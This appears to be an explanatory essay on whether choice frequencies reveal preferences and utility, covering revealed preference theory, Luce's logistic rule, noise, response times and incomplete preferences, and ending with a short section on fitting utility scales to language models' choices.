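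The students had only five minutes for each part of the experiment, and they probably didn't care much about wheels or bars. The results with children and rats make the finding more convincing, and so does the fact that the same formula covers Premack's successes. Premack usually exchanged one unit of one activity for one unit of the other, and at that rate an animal runs short of whichever activity it does more.

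So frequencies can pass a real test of prediction, provided that the observer combines them with the terms of exchange and doesn't read them as a ranking. But Meehl's Martian never has to suppose that the rat wants anything. Meehl says his definitions leave open whether a need lies behind every reinforcer. For example, rats will press a lever to turn off a light. He writes that one *could* say they have a need to keep it off, but he declines to decide whether that is a useful way to talk.

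### Is the matching law a tautology?

A more famous attempt to get numbers from choice frequencies comes from Richard Herrnstein. In experiments published in 1961, he let pigeons peck at two keys, each of which delivered food at unpredictable intervals, and found that they divided their pecks between the keys in about the same proportion as the food they got from them. This is the *matching law*:

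$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the rates of pecking at the two keys, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the keys deliver food. If the left key delivers food 40 times an hour and the right key 20 times, two thirds of the pecks should go to the left key. In this form the law could easily be false, since an experimenter can count the pecks and the food deliveries separately.

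Suppose a pigeon gives the left key three quarters of its pecks, though that key delivers food only 40 times to the right key's 20. The experimenter may say that the left key's food must be better, and that each delivery there is worth 1.5 of the deliveries on the right. The left key then provides the equivalent of 60 deliveries to the right key's 20, and the pigeon matches perfectly. In *On the Tautology of the Matching Law* (1971), Howard Rachlin argued that the general version of the law, on which behaviour matches the *value* of the rewards, can't be refuted, because whenever an animal fails to match, researchers can revise the values or look for another reward until it does. He thought that the law in this form is part of how psychologists measure value, and that the empirical work lies in finding out what value depends on, such as the amount of food or how long the animal waits for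 it.

Peter Killeen replied in 1972 that one can read the law either as a generalisation that experiments might refute or as part of a set of equations that define value. That seems right, and an experimenter who has worked out the figure of 1.5 from one session can test it by swapping the rates, so that the left key delivers food 20 times an hour and the right key 40. If a delivery on the left is still worth 1.5 on the right, the comparison is now 30 to 40, and the left key should get about 43% of the pecks. If it gets 70%, the figure doesn't fit the new session. She could choose another, but a figure that changes with every session doesn't measure anything about the food.

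### Choices can be inconsistent

Economists usually look for content in the pattern of choices. Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice came with a condition that choices might fail to meet, now called the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. In its simplest form, for an agent who picks exactly one option from each menu, it says:

If the agent chooses X from a menu that contains Y, she never chooses Y from a menu that contains X.

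Suppose the guest takes tea when the menu is {tea, coffee}. The next day juice is also available, and she takes coffee from {tea, coffee, juice}. Tea and coffee were available both times, so switching between them breaks the axiom. No fixed utility function fits both choices, because the first requires a higher utility for tea than for coffee and the second requires the opposite. The claim that she maximises such a function is therefore false, which answers the charge that utility theory is compatible with whatever people do.

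Shopping can break the axiom too. One week tea costs £1 and coffee £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two teas and four coffees, though she could have four teas and two coffees for £8. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on four teas and two coffees, though she could have the previous week's bundle for £8. Each week she turns down a cheaper bundle that she chooses in the other week.

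Some shopping records are weak tests of consistency. If prices never change and a shopper spends a little more each week than the week before, she can't break the axiom whatever she buys, because she could never have afforded a later week's shopping in an earlier week. An economist who reports that a shopper was consistent should also report how much chance she had to be inconsistent.

The axiom also assumes that her tastes don't change. She can't choose from both menus at once, so an observer who sees a reversal can always suppose that her tastes changed between the two choices. The axiom is very strict, since even the original tally of nine teas and one coffee violates it unless the observer can explain away the coffee.

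Another kind of inconsistency arises because people can't taste very small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar, the next with one grain, and so on up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a coffee drinker who dislikes sugar will be indifferent between any cup and its neighbour. If indifference carried over from each pair to the next, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last. She isn't, even though her wants needn't have changed anywhere along the row.

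### When a reversal makes sense

Amartya Sen objects that such patterns don't show that anything has gone wrong until we know what the chooser is trying to do. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagines someone invited in for tea by an acquaintance. The guest stays if the choice is between tea and going home, but goes home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. This breaks the weak axiom, but it is sensible because the guest has learned something about the host from the offer. Good manners can have the same effect. A person who won't take the last apple in a bowl may take one of the same kind when there are two.

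Sen points out that choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other on their own. To find a contradiction between two choices, we have to consider something besides the choices themselves, such as the person's aims or values.

His point applies to the guest. Suppose she likes fresh coffee best but suspects that her host serves yesterday's. She knows that he buys juice and coffee on the same trip, so when she sees the juice, she infers that the coffee is fresh and takes it. Her desires are the same on both mornings, but the menu has changed her beliefs.

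The economist can reply that "coffee" was two different options. On the first morning she turned down coffee that was probably stale, and on the second she chose coffee that was probably fresh, so her choices don't violate the axiom. This reply is reasonable here, but if an observer may split options whenever he likes, he can treat "coffee on Tuesday" and "coffee on Wednesday" as different things. Then no choice could violate the axiom, and the charge of circularity returns.

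Donald Davidson's view of preference makes this worry more pressing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares preference to length. If A could be longer than B, and B longer than C, without A being longer than C, it would be unclear what it meant to measure length with a number, so we have to try to interpret "longer than" in a way that rules this out. He thinks the same is true of "preferred to". An observer who tries hard enough to interpret people as consistent may always succeed.

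To avoid that, the observer needs a limit on splitting options. The obvious one is to split them only where the chooser notices and cares about the difference. The freshness of the coffee qualifies, and the day of the week probably doesn't. But the observer hoped to learn what she notices and cares about from her choices, and now he must know it before he can say whether those choices are consistent.

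Perfectly consistent choices don't show that people want what they choose, either. A guest who always takes whichever drink comes first in the alphabet will choose coffee over juice and juice over tea. Her choices will never violate the weak axiom, and an economist could write a utility function that fits all of them, even if she loathes coffee.

### Economics without minds

Defenders answer that an economist doesn't need to know whether people like or loathe what they choose. If the government is considering a tax on coffee, an economist needs to know how much less of it people will buy. A model that predicts this correctly is adequate for this purpose, whether people drink coffee because they love it, out of habit, or because it comes first alphabetically.

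In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that "utility maximisation" and "choice" are two names for the same thing in standard economics. On their account, a utility function is an index that describes how someone chooses from the available options. It doesn't describe her brain or her feelings, so brain scans and reports of pleasure can't refute it. The charge of circularity doesn't apply to their view, because they don't claim that utility causes choice.

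For defenders, a summary of choices can still be false, because it also predicts choices that nobody has observed yet. If an economist fits a utility function to this year's purchases and uses it to forecast next year's at new prices, the forecast may be badly wrong.

Historically, this is a radical position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists of the 1930s who dropped measurable pleasure from their theories still thought of preferences as mental evaluations, and Samuelson himself may later have changed his mind about removing mental concepts altogether. Philosophers still disagree about whether economists' "preference" is the everyday mental notion or a separate theoretical one.

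### Romeo's choice

Daniel Hausman replies that choices reveal preferences only if the observer also knows what the chooser believes. In his example, Romeo finds Juliet asleep in the tomb, thinks she is dead, and drinks poison. He could have left with her if he had waited a little, so he chose death when life with Juliet was available. The simple rule for revealed preference implies that he thought death at least as good as life with Juliet. In fact he preferred life with her but didn't know it was possible.

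The same difficulty arises at breakfast. Suppose one guest rates fresh coffee at 10, tea at 6 and stale coffee at 0, and weighs the coffee ratings by how likely she thinks the coffee is to be fresh or stale. If she thinks the chance that it is fresh is $p$, coffee is worth $10p$ to her, and she takes tea whenever $p$ is below 0.6. Another guest rates even fresh coffee at only 5, so she takes tea whatever she thinks about the pot. As long as the first guest's $p$ stays below 0.6, both guests take tea every morning. An observer can't work out the first guest's ratings or beliefs just from seeing her choose tea. If he also knew her beliefs, he could rule out some sets of ratings, and if he knew her ratings, he could learn something about her beliefs.

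Johanna Thoma, in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021), agrees that economists can't describe the options without some reference to the chooser's mind, so they should describe them as the chooser sees them. As Romeo saw it, he could either die or live without Juliet, and his choice correctly reveals which of those he preferred. Thoma argues that this is a limited concession. Beliefs help determine what the options are, but a preference between them can still be a pattern in what the chooser chooses, and economists can go on working much as before.

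This handles the Romeo case, and it seems to be the best version of the view. But it requires the observer to know much more than the record of choices. If he has to ask the guest whether she thinks the coffee is fresh, he is relying on what she says about her mind, and it becomes harder to explain why he may not also ask how much she likes coffee. Thoma can answer that an economist should use only as much psychology as the job requires, which may be very little when forecasting sales.

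### Are preferences mental states?

Franz Dietrich and Christian List think economists should go further. In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), they argue that preferences and beliefs are real mental states, on a par with the unobservable things physicists study, such as electrons. All the evidence for electrons comes from instruments. Physicists still accept that electrons exist, rather than treating "electron" as shorthand for instrument readings, because their best theories can't do without them. Dietrich and List say economists should treat preferences the same way if their best theories of behaviour refer to them.

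Like Mele, Dietrich and List distinguish preferences from the evidence for them, so an economist can rely entirely on choices as evidence and still hold that preferences are mental states that help produce those choices. They also reject the idea that behaviour must be explained by brain processes rather than mental states, so they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists needn't become neuroscientists.

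The comparison with electrons is weak in one respect. Physicists detect electrons in many different ways, and the results agree on the electron's charge and mass. The same confidence in preferences would be justified if people's choices, effort and statements gave the same ranking, but it isn't obvious that they do. Still, this doubt is a reason to investigate, though only for someone who thinks preferences are something beyond the choices themselves.

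Even on the mental view, it isn't obvious which mental state a choice would reveal. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. One can say that she preferred wine but kept her promise, or that, given the promise, she preferred water. Hausman calls the first an *overall* preference, which reflects most of what matters to her and can compete with her duties, and the second a *total* preference, which reflects everything that matters to her.

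Fanciullo traces the difference to two senses of "desire". Someone who dreads the dentist but goes anyway must have wanted to go in the thin sense that something moved her to go. In the fuller sense of being attracted to the idea, she wanted to stay at home. A choice is reasonable evidence of desire in the thin sense, but the host will get the wrong answer if he watches what Jill drinks to learn which drink appeals to her.

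### What the summary view gives up

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Thoma lets descriptions of options include some facts about the mind. Dietrich and List accept that behaviour may be the only evidence for preferences, and Hausman can agree that choices are good evidence of preferences once the observer knows what the chooser believes. Gul and Pesendorfer do not object to psychologists studying whatever they like, and claim only that the results don't test economic models.

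The remaining disagreement is about whether a utility number represents anything besides choices. If it does, it might measure how strongly someone is motivated, and it might be wrong. If it doesn't, the charge of circularity fails, but only because defenders no longer claim that the number measures motivation.

Many economists will find this limitation acceptable, since they were never trying to measure longing. It matters much more to the host. An economist who holds the summary view can tell him how many teabags to buy. But if he asks whether his guest would love a coffee, the economist can only say how often she has taken one and how often she is likely to take one in future.

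## When can choice frequencies be turned into amounts of utility?

The guest's one cup of coffee is an inconsistency under the weak axiom of revealed preference, but many economists and psychologists think it is informative. They reason that she would often choose coffee if she preferred tea only slightly, and hardly ever if she preferred tea strongly. So how often she chooses coffee might show how much she prefers tea.

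The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. People judging which of two lamps is brighter make more mistakes when the lamps are nearly equally bright. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, call this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. An experimenter can check the right answer about lamps with a light meter, but no instrument measures how much someone wants a drink, so the observer has to infer the difference in value from the variation in choices.

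### From bets to a curve

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee tried this in 1951 with small gambles. They looked for bets that a person accepted about half the time, and took the even split to mean that the person was indifferent between betting and passing. Suppose a man splits evenly when a bet gives him one chance in three of winning 12 cents and two chances in three of losing 5. Let the utility of no change be 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents be −1. If the bet is worth the same to him as passing, then

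$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,u(12) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,(-1) = 0$$

and winning 12 cents has a utility of 2. Other bets give the utilities of other sums. Mosteller and Nogee then turned to the bets they hadn't used in the calculation. As Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors report, people didn't always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they did so more often when the gap was larger. That is a test in a second situation, of the kind Meehl asked for.

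In 1958 Gerard Debreu worked out when differences in utility can represent choice frequencies. His main condition concerns four options. If the guest takes tea over coffee at least as often as she takes juice over water, she must also take tea over juice at least as often as coffee over water. This is because if the utility of tea minus that of coffee is at least as large as juice minus water, then tea minus juice is at least as large as coffee minus water. When the condition holds and the options are varied enough, there are utility numbers on an interval scale whose differences rank the pairs in the same order as the frequencies do.

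R. Duncan Luce's 1959 model goes further and gives the exact shape of the curve. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) set out its two assumptions in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*. The first is that in any pair, each option has some chance of being chosen. The second, the *choice axiom*, is that the chance of choosing tea from the whole menu equals the chance of choosing a hot drink from that menu, multiplied by the chance of choosing tea when only the hot drinks are on offer. The odds of choosing tea over coffee therefore stay the same whatever else is on the menu.

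Suppose the guest chooses tea four times as often as juice when offered tea or juice, and coffee twice as often as juice when offered coffee or juice. By Luce's axiom, she should choose tea over coffee at odds of 4 to 2, or on two mornings out of three. An observer can make this prediction before she has ever been offered tea or coffee, then offer her that pair to test it. Taking natural logarithms turns the ratios into differences in utility. If juice has a utility of 0, coffee has 0.69 and tea has 1.39.

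For two options, Luce's model gives the *logistic rule*:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{u_A-u_B}{s}\right)}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities and $s$ is the amount of choice noise. To get from a frequency to a utility gap, the observer turns the formula round:

$$\frac{u_A-u_B}{s} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

| Share of choices that go to tea | Odds of tea against coffee | Utility gap, in units of noise |
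|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

An increase in choice frequency from 90% to 99% represents a slightly bigger change in utility than an increase from 50% to 90%. Near 100%, small changes in frequency represent large changes in the utility gap between the options.

So the guest's nine teas and one coffee give a gap of about 2.2 noise units. The odds of 9 to 1 don't mean that she wants tea nine times as much, since an interval scale has no true zero. With only ten mornings of data, the 95% confidence interval for her long-run rate of choosing tea is about 56% to 99.7%, which puts the gap between 0.2 and 6 noise units. Ninety teas in a hundred mornings would narrow that to between 1.5 and 3.

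Luce's axiom works less well when some of the options are nearly the same, a well-known weakness that textbooks usually illustrate with red and blue buses. Suppose a guest takes tea and coffee equally often, and her host then puts out the same tea in a second pot of a different colour. The axiom implies that the odds of each pot of tea against coffee stay at 1 to 1, so she will take coffee only a third of the time. But the second pot gives her no reason to avoid coffee, so she will more likely go on taking it half the time and divide her teas between the two pots.

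### Strong preference or steady choosing?

Maria cares a lot whether she gets tea or coffee, but she is easily distracted. Her utility gap is 2 and her noise is 2. Her brother Tom cares half as much and chooses more carefully, with a gap of 1 and a noise of 1. Under the logistic rule, both would choose tea on 73% of mornings. A gap of 200 and a noise of 200 would produce the same figure, because the frequency depends only on the gap divided by the noise.

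This does little harm when the observer studies one person in steady conditions, because he can set her noise to 1 and compare her utility gaps with each other. It becomes a problem when he compares two people, or the same person at two times. If a guest's share of teas falls from 90% to 73%, she may like tea less, or she may be sleeping badly and choosing less consistently.

In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) estimate utility and noise together from choices between lotteries. They set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1. They also assume that more money is always better, that each extra pound matters no more than the last, and that the errors follow a distribution that leads to the logistic rule.

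A simple case shows how lotteries help. Suppose a person's worst outcome is nothing, with a utility of 0, and her best is £100, with a utility of 1. A 60% chance of £100 then has an expected utility of 0.6 and a 50% chance has 0.5, whatever her attitude to risk. If she picks the better lottery 73% of the time, a gap of 0.1 must equal one noise unit, so $s$ is 0.1. If she chooses £40 for certain as often as the 60% chance of £100, then £40 has a utility of 0.6.

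Chen and Liu tested their method on a simulated decision-maker, so their tests show how well it works when its assumptions are true. The method also doesn't show whether Maria or Tom wants the money more. It sets the best outcome at 1 for both of them by convention, but £100 may matter far more to Maria. A high estimate of Tom's noise could mean that he is careless or that he already has plenty of money.

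Real choices are quite noisy. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people facing risky choices are consistent about 75–85% of the time. If "consistent" means making the same choice on a second occasion, and if all the pairs of options were equally hard to choose between, 80% consistency would correspond to choosing the favoured option 89% of the time, or a utility gap of about 2.1 noise units.

Noise also depends on how the experimenter asks the questions. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2024) analyses the choices of 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, who each answered 55 questions about lotteries for real money. In the paper's model, a student first decides whether a question is worth the effort, and answers at random if it isn't.

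Some of the questions came in a simple format, with an easy first and last choice and a visible pattern in between, while others came in a more complex format. Whether a student's estimated risk aversion was above or below the tipping point for a pair of lotteries explained 75% of the variation between students' choices on the simple questions, but only 20% on the complex ones. When Belzil and Jagelka left effort out of the model, their estimate of the median student's risk aversion was off by about 50% on the complex questions but hardly changed on the simple ones.

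The logistic rule can't reproduce the effect of inattention on choice frequencies. Suppose the guest is half asleep on two mornings in ten and on those mornings picks a pot at random. Even if she would never choose coffee when awake, she will end up with it about once in ten mornings. The observer will interpret her choosing the other drink 90% of the time as a moderate preference of 2.2 noise units, although she took the coffee only because she was half asleep. He can't correct for this unless he knows how often she was paying attention.

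### When the answer is always tea

If the guest takes tea on 20 mornings out of 20, the formula gives no finite answer, because the odds are 20 to 0. The observer can still set a lower limit on the gap. A guest whose true rate was 86% would have about one chance in twenty of such a run, so the observer can be fairly confident that the gap is at least 1.8 noise units. He can't set an upper limit, because a run of 20 teas has a probability of 87% with a gap of 5 and is practically certain with a gap of 10 or 1,000.

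In an example from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, a person chooses between square barcodes and receives one euro for each black square in the one she picks, so the value of each barcode is known. With unlimited time, she counts the squares and always takes the best barcode, whether it has one more black square than the next best or fifty more. Her choices then reveal the order of the barcodes but not the size of the differences. With no time at all, she takes whichever catches her eye. With limited time, she forms a rough impression and sometimes gets it wrong. Her choices carry information about the size of the differences only in this last case, so frequencies can measure the strength of a preference only because people make mistakes.

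Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues build the time limit into the formula. For two options and a time limit $t$, it comes to

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{u_A-u_B}{\lambda(t)} + (\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$$

The noise $\lambda(t)$ shrinks as the person gets more time. The $\alpha$ terms are a starting bias towards one option, which comes from habit or from what stands out and is unrelated to what she would find out by thinking. Suppose a guest takes tea 73% of the time when she has to grab a pot instantly, and 95% of the time when she has a few seconds to think. The left-hand side is 2.9 when she has time to think. It is 1 when she has to choose instantly, and that part is bias, perhaps because the tea is nearer. Her preference accounts for only the remaining 1.9.

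If his guest chooses tea over coffee every time, the host can also estimate the gap without hurrying her, by finding a drink she ranks between the two. If she takes tea over juice 90% of the time and juice over coffee 90% of the time, the two utility gaps of 2.2 add up to 4.4. That implies she would choose tea over coffee 98.8% of the time, which he couldn't have distinguished from 100% in 20 mornings. The sum is right only if the noise is the same for both pairs. He might also add biscuits to the coffee until she wavers, though he would then be measuring her preference for tea in units of biscuits.

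### Can the less valued option be chosen more often?

The logistic rule assumes that errors in either direction are equally likely. If they aren't, even the ranking can come out wrong.

Suppose coffee is worth 1 unit of utility more than tea to the guest, but she misjudges the difference. On four mornings out of five she overrates tea by 2 units, so tea seems better by 1 and she takes it. On the fifth she underrates tea by 8, so coffee seems better by 9 and she takes it. Her errors average out to zero, yet she picks the drink she values less 80% of the time. An observer using the logistic rule would conclude that she clearly prefers tea.

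Something similar can happen in a crowd without anyone making a mistake. If eighty customers slightly prefer tea and twenty are desperate for coffee, a café will sell mostly tea, though on average its customers may care more about getting coffee. (This assumes that one can compare how much different people care.)

Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors point out that choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise, and that one can "learn" anything from them by picking suitable assumptions. They propose timing the choices, because people usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. The difference seems enormous to the guest only on the mornings when she chooses coffee, so we would expect her to choose coffee quickly and tea slowly.

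Let $p$ be the frequency of the more popular option $x$, and let $F_x(t)$ be the share of choices of $x$ that the person makes within time $t$. $F_y(t)$ is the same for the less popular option $y$. One can conclude that $x$ is worth at least as much as $y$ if

$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ makes this easier to read. At every point on the clock, the person must have chosen $x$ at least as many times as $y$. Here are two guests who each take tea on 80 mornings and coffee on 20:

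| Time since the host asked | First guest: teas and coffees chosen by then | Second guest: teas and coffees chosen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 and 2 | 2 and 15 |
| 2 seconds | 40 and 8 | 30 and 20 |
| 3 seconds | 70 and 15 | 60 and 20 |
| 5 seconds | 80 and 20 | 80 and 20 |

The first guest's record satisfies the condition at all these times, but the second guest's doesn't, because after one second she has chosen coffee far more often than tea.

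The proof relies on the fact that a guest chooses within one second exactly when one drink seems better to her by more than a certain amount. If she has chosen tea at least as often as coffee by then, tea seems better by more than that amount at least as often as coffee does. If this is true at every time, it is true of every amount, so the amount by which tea seems better, averaged over all the mornings, can't be negative. If her errors average out to zero, that average is the amount by which tea really is better for her.

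The observer should withhold judgement about the second guest. He can't conclude that she prefers coffee, because by the end she has chosen tea more often. So the test either confirms the ranking that the frequencies suggest or is inconclusive.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that their condition holds whenever the noise is symmetric, as it is under the logistic rule, and easier choices are quicker. An observer who trusts the logistic rule therefore loses nothing by also timing the choices. If the condition fails in a large set of data, one of the observer's assumptions is false.

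When the noise is symmetric, we can also use response times to infer preferences between options that have never been offered together. Suppose a guest chooses tea over coffee 80% of the time. Coffee seems better to her on the other 20% of mornings, so by symmetry tea must seem better by more than twice its real lead on another 20%. Those are the quickest quarter of her tea choices. The time that separates them from the rest, say 1.2 seconds, therefore corresponds to exactly twice tea's real lead over coffee.

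If the same guest takes tea over juice 60% of the time, the matching point comes after the quickest two thirds of her tea choices. If that point falls at 2 seconds, it is later than the one for coffee. A later point means a smaller difference in utility, so tea's lead over juice is smaller than its lead over coffee, and she must prefer juice to coffee. In general, the matching point comes after the quickest $(1-p)/p$ of the choices of the more popular option, where $p$ is the share of the time that option is chosen. Average times can't be used instead. In 2018 Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors knew of no study that had used this measure, though they thought its predictions would be easy to test.

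Response times can mislead too. Random delays don't matter much, but systematic ones do. If the coffee is at the far end of the table, the guest may take longer to choose it for reasons unrelated to how good it seems. A choice may also be slow because it is difficult in some way other than the options being close in value.

### Indifferent, or unable to compare?

When someone splits her choices evenly between two options, the logistic rule assigns the options equal utility. That is correct for a man who doesn't care which of two brands of teabag he uses. But a woman deciding between a job abroad and staying near her elderly father might also go back and forth, because she cares about both and can't compare them. Philosophers often distinguish the cases by slightly improving one option. A free biscuit with one brand would settle the man's choice, but another £100 a year from the job probably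 wouldn't settle the woman's.

The economist Georgios Gerasimou looked for the same difference in an experiment in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021). His 282 participants saw 50 menus, each with two, three or four bundles of gift cards. Every bundle was worth £20. Participants could tick as many bundles on a menu as they liked, and at the end they received a bundle from one menu picked at random. Anyone who had ticked every bundle on that menu got one of them at random, so ticking them all was risky unless they didn't mind which one they got. Half of the participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end, at a small cash cost.

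Gerasimou compared each person's answers with three models. In one, the person can rank everything, though some options may tie. The other two allow for pairs that the person can't compare:

- **Choosing only a clear best.** The person picks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise puts off the decision. She is indifferent between two bundles if she always ticks both or neither when both are on offer. She can't compare them if she never ticks either one when the other is there.
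- **Choosing anything that isn't beaten.** The person picks any option that nothing else on the menu is better than. She is indifferent between two bundles if, again, she always treats them alike. She can't compare them if she ticks only the first on one menu and only the second on another.

The first of these gives the firmer distinction. Under the second, anything that looks like indifference could also be an inability to compare.

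About 56% of the participants came within ten decisions, out of fifty, of fitting one of the models perfectly. Simulated participants who answered at random never came closer than 18 decisions. The model with a complete ranking was best for 35% of the participants, and the models with gaps in the ranking were best for 21%. Of the 57 people best described by a model with gaps, 36 showed both indifference between some bundles and an inability to compare others. In a later analysis, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) reports that about 55% fit one of the models well, 33% with a complete ranking and 22% with gaps.

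That leaves over 40% of participants whom none of the models describes well, even though they were choosing among a handful of gift cards. The method identifies people who *behave as if* they can't compare two bundles, but someone might also put off a choice because she is tired of ticking boxes. However, people who deferred took about 6 seconds over two bundles and about 13 over four, so they had probably been looking at the options, which counts against this explanation.

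The option of not choosing also made people more consistent. Among those who could defer, 13% made choices that fitted a complete ranking perfectly, not counting the menus they deferred, compared with 4% of those who had to choose. Dropping the hardest menus makes it easier to be consistent, but simulations that took this into account still showed more consistency among the people who could defer. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in two earlier experiments with real goods.

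Some of what an observer records as choice noise may come from insisting on an answer. A person who can't compare two things but has to choose may well choose differently next time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects to forced comparisons because they treat a choice as decisive even when the person was conflicted or indifferent. It argues that people's reports of indifference show where a decision rule can be flexible, while their reports of conflict show where the moral difficulties lie. A choice frequency of 50% doesn't show whether a person was indifferent or conflicted.

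### Confidence is a different quantity

Asking people how sure they are is not a reliable way to check what their choice frequencies mean. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who chooses steadily and feels confident does not necessarily understand the choice well, and that the better option need not be far ahead of the other. The paper compares three things: how random someone's choices are, how confident she is of having picked the better option, and how well she understands the problem, meaning how much utility she can expect from choosing with the information she has. An observer who knows how two situations compare on any two of these cannot infer how they compare on the third.

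Two hypothetical antique dealers each choose one vase from each of a hundred pairs. Ninety pairs are common pottery, with one vase worth £1 more than the other, and ten are porcelain, with one worth £100 more. The first dealer knows pottery perfectly but can only guess about porcelain, and for the second dealer it is the other way round.

| | First dealer | Second dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the choice would vary on a repeat | 10 | 90 |
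| Expected number of correct choices | 95 | 55 |
| Expected gain over always taking the worse vase | £590 | £1,045 |

The first dealer chooses more steadily and is right to be more confident, but the second makes far more money. Confidence and steadiness depend on how often a person ranks the options correctly, but the gain also depends on how much is at stake each time.

Chambers and his co-authors also find conditions under which the measures agree. When a task rewards only correct answers, as when people judge which lamp is brighter, confidence and understanding go together. For ordinary choices, they suggest asking how much a person would need to be paid to switch to the other option, which tracks understanding if the payment can be measured in utility. Methods that work for perceptual judgments may therefore not work for ordinary choices. The findings also complicate the idea that a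 count of choices is valid if other measures rise and fall with it, because a person's confidence may not match the count even when both are accurate.

### Utility scales for language models

Researchers have applied the same reasoning to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers already use the logistic rule to learn from people's comparisons which answers a model should give, as Chen and Liu mention. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead had the models themselves choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility scale to each model's answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that a model's answers shift with the wording and format of the question. Suppose a model picks outcome A over outcome B 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Pooling the answers equally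 gives 60%, which the logistic rule turns into a small preference for A of 0.4 noise units, even though the first wording alone gives a much larger preference for A and the second gives a small preference for B. A better test would be to fit the scale with one set of wordings and see whether it predicts the answers to another.

Language models make it unusually easy to show how choice frequencies confuse preference with noise. A model gives each possible next word a score, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which word it picks. When the model has to answer with a single letter, A or B, halving the temperature doubles the gap between their scores as measured in units of noise. A model that picked A 73% of the time will now pick it 88% of the time, even though the scores themselves haven't changed. A forced choice between A and B also doesn't let the model answer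 that it has no preference, so an even split is ambiguous in the same way as it is for Gerasimou's participants.

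## Why can choice data not tell "can't" from "don't care"?

A longer tally won't show the difference between Ruth and Anna, the two guests who each took nine teas and one coffee. Ruth dislikes coffee, and the lid of the coffee jar is too stiff for Anna's fingers. Random variation in their choices averages out over many mornings, but both of these causes persist and will keep each guest's coffee count low.

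The difficulty of telling "can't" from "don't care" is easiest to see when an observer knows only what people end up with. Suppose Omar goes fishing on 80% of evenings and catches something a quarter of the time, while Lena goes on 20% of evenings and always catches something. Both have fresh fish for supper on 20% of evenings, so a neighbour who counts only those suppers will find no difference between them, even though Omar goes fishing four times as often.

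The neighbour observes only a product:

share of evenings with fish = share of evenings spent fishing × share of trips that succeed

If the product is 0.2, each factor must be at least 0.2. The neighbour can't narrow either factor further, since going out on half of all evenings and succeeding on 40% of trips would also give 0.2. With a few more years of suppers, the neighbour could estimate the product more precisely, but the range of possible values for each factor would be just as wide. Economists say that data *identify* an unknown quantity when, given stated assumptions, they allow it only one value. Here the data on suppers identify the product but neither factor.

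The psychologist Fritz Heider described the same two factors in 1958. *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation* (Weiner and Kukla, 1970) reports his view that a person reaches a goal only if she *can* and also *tries*. "Can" covers personal characteristics such as ability and intelligence, and "try" covers motivation. If both are necessary, a success is more informative than a failure. A pupil who passes an exam without luck or help must have had the ability and made the effort. A failure could reflect low ability, lack of effort, or both, as Weiner notes in *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*.

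The neighbour can solve the fishing puzzle by looking out of the window at six o'clock to see who leaves with a rod. But Heider's "try" combines how much people want something with whether they expect to get it, and we need to separate the two here. People who care a great deal about something may not try to get it if they expect to fail.

### Why it isn't enough to watch people try

Ana and Ben could each take a music exam that comes with a certificate. Suppose people try for something when

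value × believed chance of success > cost

Preparing for the exam has a cost of 2 for both of them. Ana would love the certificate and values it at 10, but she thinks she has only a 10% chance of passing. Ben is certain he would pass, but he values the certificate at only 1.5. Neither of them enters, and an observer who counts attempts will record two zeros. Here is what happens if the observer changes something:

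| Change | Ana: value × chance | Ben: value × chance | Who enters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | Neither |
| Ana's believed chance rises to 90% | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | Ana |
| The prize is worth 1 more | 11 × 0.1 = 1.1 | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 | Ben |
| The prize is worth 12 more | 22 × 0.1 = 2.2 | 13.5 × 1 = 13.5 | Both |

Ana needs a better chance, and Ben needs a better reason. Any addition of more than 10 to the prize brings in both of them, so an observer who tried only a very large prize would again see no difference. (Very large incentives raise further problems about what people are able to do.)

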